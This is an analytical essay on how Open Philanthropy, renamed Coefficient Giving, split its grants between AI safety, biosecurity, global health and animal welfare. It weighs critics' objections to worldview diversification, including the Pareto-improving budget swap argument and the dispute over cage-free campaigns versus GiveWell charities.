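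The 2026 total consists of commitments, part of which grantees will spend in later years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was due to receive $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might not be trustworthy, was due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

Funding for technical safety research, a narrower category, grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its share of the broader AI total rose from about 27% to 45%, and it accounted for about three fifths of that total's increase between the two years.

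### Was it more than half?

For years, long-term causes received less than half of each year's grant money. AI and biosecurity together received $198 million in 2024, about 30% of the total implied by the growth figures in the chief executive's letter. In 2025 they received $416 million of a total that exceeded $1 billion, or at most about 42%.

The share going to AI and biosecurity probably passed half in 2026. They were on course to receive at least $1.15 billion, so their share would stay below half only if all other causes together received more than that. This is possible, because near-term giving was also growing fast, but Coefficient Giving would have to pay out most of its new $1 billion commitment to GiveWell within the year.

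The figures for 2025 are less conclusive. The description of the AI total does not mention governance and policy grants, which Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) lists separately from technical research and capacity building. If total giving was exactly $1 billion, another $84 million for AI policy and other long-term causes would have brought the share to half.

Money from other donors also complicates the calculation, because Karnofsky's forecast was about the capital that Open Philanthropy could allocate, which then came almost entirely from Tuna and Moskovitz. In 2025, other donors supplied over $200 million of the total, and many of them wanted to support particular causes. If all of that money went to near-term work, AI and biosecurity received about 52% of the remaining $800 million. If it all went to AI and biosecurity, their share of the remainder was 27%. *Our Progress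 in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) notes that the organisation's database generally leaves out other donors' grants, so public grant records do not show how that money was divided.

A share of yearly grants is also different from a share of capital. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion intends to spend half of it on long-term causes. In its first decade it gives away $2 billion, but only 30% of that, or $600 million, goes to those causes. Ignoring investment returns, it can still reach its target by giving them $4.4 billion of the remaining $8 billion. A decade well below half would therefore raise the share it needs to give later only from 50% to 55%.

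Open Philanthropy expected something like this. Its review of 2017 described long-term work as "less shovel-ready" than near-term work, and it considered saving money for long-term work. But the 2018 post listed the 50% figure among the results likely to guide its giving over the next one to five years, and after five years the long-term share was about 30%. The figure was much too high as a forecast of annual budgets over that period, though it could still prove right as a plan for the whole fortune.

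### Near-term giving grew as well

In 2021, Open Philanthropy announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations, equal to as much as three quarters of its total giving that year. It then cut this support to $100 million a year while planning to double its spending on catastrophic risks, so the balance moved towards long-term causes at that point. But it also planned to maintain or increase its other near-term programmes, so near-term giving did not simply shrink to make room for AI.

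The cuts did not last. In December 2025, GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026, a little over 10% of expected giving. This was close to the share Karnofsky had once wanted for straightforward charity, but the reasons were different. Coefficient Giving now thought the weakest grants GiveWell would approve were about as cost-effective as its own global health grants. Good Ventures also had more money and wanted to spend it sooner.

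By July 2026, the near-term commitment had risen to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell had expanded its research staff from 38 to 79 in two years and lowered its bar for grants from eight times its benchmark to six times. Coefficient Giving was also increasing its grants for farm animals. Much of the growth in AI funding therefore came from an increase in total giving rather than from cuts to other causes.

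### Why the AI money grew

Changes in the funders' wealth affected the two sides unequally. Berger expected a fall in assets to hurt near-term grants more, because most of them were about equally good. Suppose ten health grants score between 100 and 120, and ten AI grants score between 10 and 2,000 on a separate scale. If a poorer funder raises the passing score on both scales from 100 to 130, every health grant fails, but most of the AI grants that passed before still pass. By the same reasoning, health giving should recover quickly when the funder becomes richer, as it did in 2026.

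The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 also cut expected future funding for work on catastrophic risks by more than half. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major funder of this work, and Open Philanthropy had expected his Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars over time. Berger assumed that returns were roughly logarithmic, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Under that assumption, halving the expected total doubles the good that the next dollar can do.

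Berger estimated in 2024 that the set of catastrophic-risk grants above Open Philanthropy's funding bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though that growth might be slowing. The organisation could not always keep up. Its grants in this area grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. In 2025 Berger admitted that it had expanded technical safety grants too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior people and partly because it was disappointed with its earlier grants. It had also been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive, since researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

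Expectations about AI also changed. Berger wrote in the March 2026 letter that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much better predictions than he had. He warned that AI giving might still not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money later. Within months, Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its AI giving. It cited shorter timelines and a possible wave of new donors, and wanted organisations to start growing before that money arrived. It had simplified its approvals and once agreed to a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, but it still considered staff time its main constraint.

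None of these causes depends on worldview buckets, because a funder that ranked all its grants on one scale would also have responded to better projects and shorter timelines, perhaps more strongly.

### A floor and a ceiling

The effect of the buckets is easier to see in the earlier years. Karnofsky had expected a single measure of good to send nearly all the money to longtermist causes, so the buckets limited AI funding by comparison. Through 2022, Open Philanthropy spent about 70% of its money on causes that a strict longtermist would probably have passed over, if only to save the money for later. This limit did little to slow AI grants at the time, because the main constraint on longtermist spending was the supply of good opportunities. It mostly left AI safety with a smaller reserve for the future.

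A funder that insisted on evidence of results would have given AI safety less, because there was little such evidence for the early grants. Berger, who was leading much of the near-term giving at the time, wrote that he had at first doubted whether the work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. From 2021 near-term and longtermist giving had separate chief executives, with Karnofsky in charge of the longtermist grants, so the AI staff did not have to compete with malaria nets by Berger's standards. The buckets gave AI safety a minimum level of funding while the case for it was still speculative, and this probably mattered more than the limit they placed on it.

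The March 2026 letter describes an approach closer to a common measure than the 2018 post might suggest. Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving had historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". This means moving money to the fund where an extra dollar would do more good, until the difference disappears. That is straightforward for two health programmes that share a measure of success, but doing it between AI safety and farm animal welfare requires the kind of exchange rate that Karnofsky thought might not exist.

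Berger acknowledged that the organisation still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but these were less pressing because nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026. He wanted staff to think less about small differences between grants and more about creating new organisations, because some of the best grants had become possible only after staff recruited a founder.

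### From longtermism to catastrophic risks

Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023. Berger explained that risks from AI and engineered pandemics were not only long-term issues. The 2018 post had already said in passing that a large enough reduction in these risks could be worth paying for because of its benefits to people alive now.

Karnofsky gave a rough illustration at EA Global. His staff had looked for a longtermist grant that could absorb almost unlimited money, to serve as that bucket's last dollar. They settled on technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic, which they thought could use more than $10 billion. They estimated that this would cost about $245 trillion per extinction prevented, or $35,000 for each of the roughly 7 billion people then alive. Karnofsky said this was roughly comparable to the cost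 per death averted by GiveWell's top charities, though he called the analysis "very questionable".

If people have 40 years left on average, $35,000 per life is nearly $900 per year of life, almost nine times the $100 that Karnofsky quoted for malaria nets in 2016. Preventing deaths in smaller pandemics would narrow the gap. But the $35,000 estimate was for what was meant to be the weakest grant in the bucket, and Karnofsky expected most longtermist grants to do better. A grant ten times as good would be more cost-effective than the nets even for someone who gave future generations no weight.

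*Tom Barnes's Quick takes* suggested that talking about catastrophic risks might attract more money to causes that longtermists favour, but at the expense of longtermist work that does not fit that description. Some of the work on Karnofsky's 2018 list, such as improving how governments make decisions, fits less neatly under the new name than under the old one. The AI programme became "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025, partly because some people had mistaken its concern with risk for opposition to technology. Its priorities stayed the same, and the vast majority of its grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes.

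The change also makes the 50% forecast harder to interpret. In 2018 the longtermist bucket's standard was the odds of a good future for civilisation. A portfolio named after a set of risks can attract people who reject that standard, especially if they expect dangerous AI within a few years. Even if AI and biosecurity received well over half of the grants in 2026, that would not show that the funders had become more confident in longtermism.

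## Objections to separate budgets and to the choice of worldviews

Most of Open Philanthropy's critics within effective altruism shared its aim of doing as much good as possible, and some thought that spreading the money hindered that aim. Michael Dickens, who writes about how to compare charitable causes, made this case early on, when the organisation could spend about $200 million a year. Open Philanthropy had estimated that one of its criminal justice reform grants would avert a year in prison for every $29. Dickens estimated that cage-free campaigns avert 38 to 250 years of cage confinement per dollar. On these estimates, a dollar does equal good in either cause only if averting a year in prison is 1,100 to 7,200 times as good as averting a year in a cage.

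Dickens did not think diminishing returns could close such a gap. If the animal grants were 1,000 times as good, their returns would have to fall 1,000-fold before prison reform became the better use of money, and he guessed that spending on farm animals could grow at least tenfold before that happened. He therefore thought a large donor should concentrate on a few causes, or even one. He considered dividing money among moral theories in proportion to his confidence in each and allowing trades between them, which is close to what Karnofsky later proposed. But he was so confident that animals and future people matter that very little money would have gone to the other theories.

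Dickens therefore objected less to buckets than to the credences that set their size. Karnofsky also had practical reasons for funding prison reform, chiefly that Open Philanthropy could learn from quick results, and Dickens's ratio does not affect those reasons. They justify funding it only for a while, though, and Open Philanthropy later made what Nuño Sempere, in the discussion of *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, called a "U-turn" on criminal justice.

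### A swap that does more good in both causes

Sempere's main objection doesn't depend on the moral weight of hens. In 2023 he imagined a funder that gives each of two causes the same amount every year, and he measured the good done by one in "greens" and by the other in "reds". Suppose the funder approves a grant that yields 10 greens and has no money left for a grant of the same size that yields 2 reds. It acts as if a green is worth more than 0.2 reds. If it also approves a grant that yields 3 reds and passes over one that yields 5 greens, it acts as if a green is worth less than 0.6 reds.

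The opportunities are different the next year, but the budgets stay the same. The second row of this table shows an invented example in which green has a poor year, red has a good one, and every grant costs $1 million.

| | Last green grant funded | Best green grant refused | Last red grant funded | Best red grant refused | Implied value of one green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (Sempere's numbers) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.6 reds |
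| Year 2 (invented) | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.5 to 2.7 reds |

The inconsistency wastes money. If the funder moves $1 million from red to green in year 1, it loses 3 reds and gains 5 greens. If it moves $1 million from green to red in year 2, it loses 4 greens and gains 6 reds. Each cause still receives the same total, but the funder ends up with 1 more green and 3 more reds. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes something better and nothing worse. Such a change is possible whenever the two ranges do not overlap, although the amounts moved each year may have to differ.

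This argument is strong because it does not require a common scale. Someone who thinks greens and reds can never be compared should still prefer more of both.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that fixed yearly budgets cause the problem, which would arise under a single worldview too. In the example, green could bring forward $1 million from year 2, giving up 4 greens to gain 5, and red could hold back $1 million in year 1, giving up 3 reds to gain 6. The gains are the same, and neither cause gives the other anything. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already allowed for some of this, because its buckets held capital that staff could save for a better year. Karnofsky's preference for stable budgets in each cause limits how much money they can move between years.

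Sempere accepted the point but still disliked exchange rates that depend on how hard each side bargains. He thought a funder would probably satisfy its preferences better by asking itself how much it valued each outcome. He also noted that a bucket that can borrow only from its own future cannot make some useful trades, such as betting a whole budget.

Ngo also favoured trade between worldviews, but warned about loans between them. Suppose the people worried about AI become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay when they calm down. That budget exists partly to protect animals in case the AI worldview is completely wrong, so the alarm of people who hold that worldview is a poor reason for a loan. Ngo suggested that the borrowers could first make concrete predictions about what would make them more or less worried. That seems right, but it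 would take a lot of new work.

Sempere illustrated how odd fixed shares can become by imagining that every animal in the world had died except one koala. A funder with a budget for animals would spend all of it on the koala, however much more good the money could do for people. Michael St. Jules answered that this happens only if the buckets are defined by cause. People with an animal-inclusive worldview care at least as much about any human as about the koala, so they would spend the money where it did more good, and the koala would probably get nothing. Open Philanthropy's 2018 post did define its buckets by worldview, and Sempere conceded the point. The defence works less well if a funder gives farm animals and human health separate budgets, as Open Philanthropy later did.

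Sempere's preferred remedy was to estimate the relative value of grants in different causes, then equalise the value of the last dollar spent across causes and years. He admitted nobody could yet do this. Estimates were fairly advanced in global health, new in animal welfare and very rudimentary for the long-term future. The research might also cost more than it was worth, but *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* puts the cost of better estimates at under $10 million, for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

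But St. Jules pointed out a bigger obstacle than money. Moral theories have no uncontroversial common scale, and choosing between candidate scales is much the same problem as choosing between the theories. Research can narrow the uncertainty about how many hens a campaign helps, but it may never establish how to weigh a hen's suffering against a human life. This is a good reply to Sempere's remedy, but it doesn't address his complaint about wasted swaps.

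The economist Karthik Tadepalli objected that few animal welfare groups could hire staff or plan if funding for the cause went from $100 million one year to $20 million the next and $300 million the year after. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years instead. Ngo worried more broadly that a funder runs into more trouble the closer it comes to pure maximising. He thought a few buckets chosen by careful reasoning were already a compromise between pure maximising and ordinary charity. Sempere answered that a funder can restrain itself in other ways, for instance by refusing to commit fraud for a good cause or by paying its staff well. Ngo's worry is a reason for some restraint, but not for preferring separate budgets to firm rules of conduct.

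### A thousandfold gap, or a tenfold one

Later in 2023, Ariel Simnegar used Rethink Priorities' moral weights, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, to argue that cage-free campaigns for hens did on average about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy had been spending about 17% of its near-termist money on animal welfare each year, and Simnegar wanted it to raise that share towards a majority over several years.

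The figure is so large that the campaigns keep their advantage under any one of three adjustments. If pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters, the campaigns are still 10 times as good. The same is true if a human's welfare counts 100 times as much as an equal amount of a hen's. Simnegar also allowed that the next dollar for the campaigns might do only a tenth as much good as the average dollar, which would leave them 100 times as good. Any two of these adjustments together would eliminate that advantage.

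Simnegar also argued that Open Philanthropy could not use controversy as an excuse. It had given most of its longtermist money to AI risk in 2017, 2019 and 2021, although thoughtful people disagreed about that too.

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for global health and wellbeing, replied that Open Philanthropy estimated the gap at the margin to be a factor of ten or less, rather than 1,000. She considered a tenfold gap well within the margin of error. By her calculation, a factor of 1,000 implied that improving a hen's conditions for 0.85 years was worth as much as a year of human life.

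She gave several reasons for the difference. Open Philanthropy thought the next grant for farm animals was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis behind Simnegar's figure. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick calculation based on early successes in the United States, and funders had since taken many of the best opportunities. Open Philanthropy also used lower moral weights, based partly on Luke Muehlhauser's work, and assumed a narrower range between good and bad experiences.

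The factor of five would reduce 1,000 to 200, so the other assumptions must account for a further factor of at least 20. Oehlsen did not want to publish numbers that her team considered so uncertain. That is understandable, but it left outsiders unable to check the most important step.

Her appeal to the margin of error is also weaker than it looks. A funder that cares only about the expected amount of good should act on its best estimate, even a poor one. If animal grants look five times as good as the alternative, uncertainty in both directions doesn't justify treating the two as equal. Within global health, funders choose between programmes based on much smaller differences, although the estimates there are more reliable.

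The more important part of the reply may be Oehlsen's statement that Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it should equalise returns between farm animal welfare and human-centred work at all. Each area had its own rough bar, and staff tried to equalise returns within each area but had not focused on comparing the two. If Open Philanthropy became confident that it should equalise returns between them, and the gap proved large, Oehlsen expected it to move money after giving staff plenty of notice. So five years after Karnofsky's post, the organisation had not decided whether separate bars were a matter of principle or a temporary answer to poor data.

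Carl Shulman, a researcher who said he was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, thought that Rethink Priorities' conclusion followed largely from its choice of the human as the fixed unit. He gave some weight to the idea that moral importance grows with the amount of computation in a brain, which would favour large brains enormously if the small brain were the unit. He still preferred animal welfare to Open Philanthropy's other near-termist grants at the margin, because so few other donors funded it. One can therefore reject the figure of 1,000 and still agree with Simnegar that the next near-termist dollar should go to animal welfare.

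### Is there a case for helping only humans?

The philosopher Richard Chappell supported worldview diversification but thought that the near-termist human-centric worldview lacked a sound basis. It seems to require a funder to give extra weight to its own species and to people alive now, and Chappell did not think either idea was plausible enough to deserve a large budget. He suspected that people fund global health to stay close to common sense. "Near-termism" is a poor name for that, because someone who cares only about the near term might conclude that shrimp, being so numerous, matter more than poor people.

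He proposed three buckets to replace the existing ones:

- **Pure suffering reduction** would pay for most work on animals. It would also cover some work on humans, such as pain relief for fetuses or care at the end of life, which would have to compete with animal welfare for money.
- **Reliable global capacity growth** would pay for global health, on the grounds that healthy people go on to work, invent and help others.
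- **High-impact long shots** would pay for work on extinction risks and other speculative projects.

A funder would then choose the shares based on how much it trusts explicit estimates of expected value, and on how it thinks the full benefits of improving human lives compare with those of relieving suffering. Chappell thought it more reasonable to be uncertain about these questions than about whether species matters. Karnofsky's defence was closer to this view than the label "human-centric" suggests, because he partly based it on distrust of guesses about moral weights.

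Chappell called his scheme radical in theory but conservative in practice. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed that it would be conservative in practice. He argued that a funder that wanted to increase human capacity would choose people by how much they could later contribute, and so would probably stop targeting those in extreme poverty. It would also have to start trying to raise birth rates if it wanted a larger population, or give up its focus on infant deaths if it didn't. And it would spend much more on education. Shah thought that most supporters of global health would find the first two changes particularly bad.

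Chappell replied that differences in cost usually outweigh differences in productivity. In an invented example, if saving a life costs $5,000 in one country and $1 million in another, the person in the richer country would have to contribute more than 200 times as much for saving them to be the better choice. He also considered saving infants a very cheap way to increase human capacity, and did not think that more money for education or child benefits would be a drastic change.

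The cost argument explains why a funder might still work in poor countries, but not why it would help the poorest people there. Saving two people in the same city may cost the same even if their likely earnings differ greatly, so Shah's objection seems largely right. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had always valued saving lives for its own sake, and that adopting a different rationale for the same grants would be less than honest. Chappell answered that he wanted the funders to change their beliefs. That is a fair aim, but it makes his proposal an argument for different grants rather than a stronger justification for the old ones.

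### Four worldviews and no single standard

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* sets out the organisation's current position. Jeremy Klemin listed it among the new explainers in the newsletter that announced Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving. The organisation now works with four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. Global Catastrophic Risk concerns unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm. Scientific and Technological Progress favours improvements in discovery that build on one another, and the Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern beyond humans.

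Coefficient Giving considers incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify. Two worldviews may disagree about what kind of thing matters, so there is no exchange rate between their values. It therefore generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, though it has no precise formula for the shares. It accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and acknowledges that its philosophical position is controversial.

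The new description of global health partly answers Chappell's objection, because it gives a reason for the work that does not depend on giving animals no moral weight. But a preference for evidence and measurable gains cannot by itself justify excluding hens, since the number moved out of cages is fairly easy to count. The four worldviews also closely match the organisation's existing programmes. Science, for example, was a practical allocation in 2018 and is now part of a worldview. This makes it hard to tell how far the worldviews determine the grants and how far they describe grants that staff already wanted to make.

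The reply to Simnegar is that no neutral scale exists on which animals could win by a factor of 1,000. If so, it is unclear what Oehlsen's estimate of a tenfold gap measured. Coefficient Giving writes that it might choose differently if one worldview came to dominate overwhelmingly, but it could hardly recognise that without some way to compare worldviews. Its March 2026 letter mentions equalising returns across some causes, which suggests that staff do make such comparisons when they think they can. Comparing only in some cases is defensible, but the organisation has not explained which cases those are.

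Sempere objected that rigid budgets can produce less good by every standard at once, and his objection remains unanswered. A funder that maximises no single standard may still be making a sensible compromise between several, but incommensurability between the standards doesn't justify a result that is worse by all of them. A rule for saving and lending between funds would solve most of this problem.

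Dividing money by credibility alone also departs from the 2018 post, in which Karnofsky wanted the amount of good at stake to count as well. In a later essay, Chappell defended the simpler rule because he did not see how to account for the stakes without the theory with the largest numbers dominating the budget again. He admitted that the resulting shares are somewhat arbitrary, but argued that people often cannot find the mistake in a persuasive argument, so it is safer to limit how much money depends on any one argument.

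### Diversifying because returns are uncertain

Tadepalli modelled a funder that divides its budget between two causes without knowing how much good a dollar does in either. If returns do not diminish and the funder maximises expected good, it gives everything to the cause with the higher expected good per dollar, however uncertain that estimate is. Under these assumptions, uncertainty about returns is not a reason to spread the money, so it cannot replace incommensurability as Coefficient Giving's reason for doing so.

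The result changes if the funder wants to limit its worst possible mistake. Suppose a dollar does between 0 and 30 units of good in cause A and between 0 and 10 in cause B. Funding only A could forgo 10 units per dollar, if A proves useless and B would have done 10, while funding only B could forgo 30. Giving three quarters of the money to A and one quarter to B limits the loss to 7.5 units per dollar, which is a quarter of 30 if A was the better cause or three quarters of 10 if B was. When neither cause can do harm, the safest shares are proportional to the highest value each might have.

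This justifies separate budgets, but it works badly for the disputes that troubled Karnofsky. Tadepalli admitted that the upper limits are largely guesses. If the highest possible value of longtermist work is a trillion times that of malaria nets, the rule gives the nets about one trillionth of the money. The limits must also be measured in the same unit.

He then modelled a risk-averse funder, for whom each extra unit of good counts for less than the one before. In his simulations, giving everything to the apparent favourite was most often the right choice but sometimes very wrong. Dividing the money in proportion to the best guess about each cause was rarely ideal, but on average it came closest to the ideal division.

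A commenter objected to risk aversion about other people's welfare. In the commenter's example, one option gives a 60% chance of helping two people and otherwise helps nobody. The other is certain to help one of the two, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently cautious funder picks the second option, although it gives each person only a 50% chance of being helped, compared with 60% under the first. Tadepalli replied that he was simply averse to risk and did not expect to persuade anyone else to be. Coefficient Giving cannot easily use this defence, because it still holds that philanthropists should aim for the greatest expected impact.

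Uncertainty can sometimes justify splitting money between causes, even for a risk-neutral funder, if returns diminish at an unknown point. In a hypothetical case, cause A yields 10 units per dollar until its good opportunities run out, and 1 unit per dollar after that. The opportunities are equally likely to run out at $50 million or at $150 million. Cause B always yields 6 units per dollar. A funder with $100 million can expect 775 million units if it gives everything to A, and 800 million if it splits the money evenly. If it knew that A's good opportunities would last until exactly $100 million, it would do best to give everything to A, which would yield 1,000 million units.

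The even split is best only because B is nearly as good as A. Past the first $50 million, a dollar given to A is expected to yield 5.5 units, slightly less than B's 6. If B yielded only 0.6 units, it should get nothing. This kind of uncertainty could support separate budgets for hens and malaria nets if Oehlsen's estimate of the gap is roughly right. But it can't justify a budget for malaria nets when longtermist grants are estimated to do billions of times more good. To justify that budget, Coefficient Giving has to deny that the two can be compared or decline to trust the estimate.
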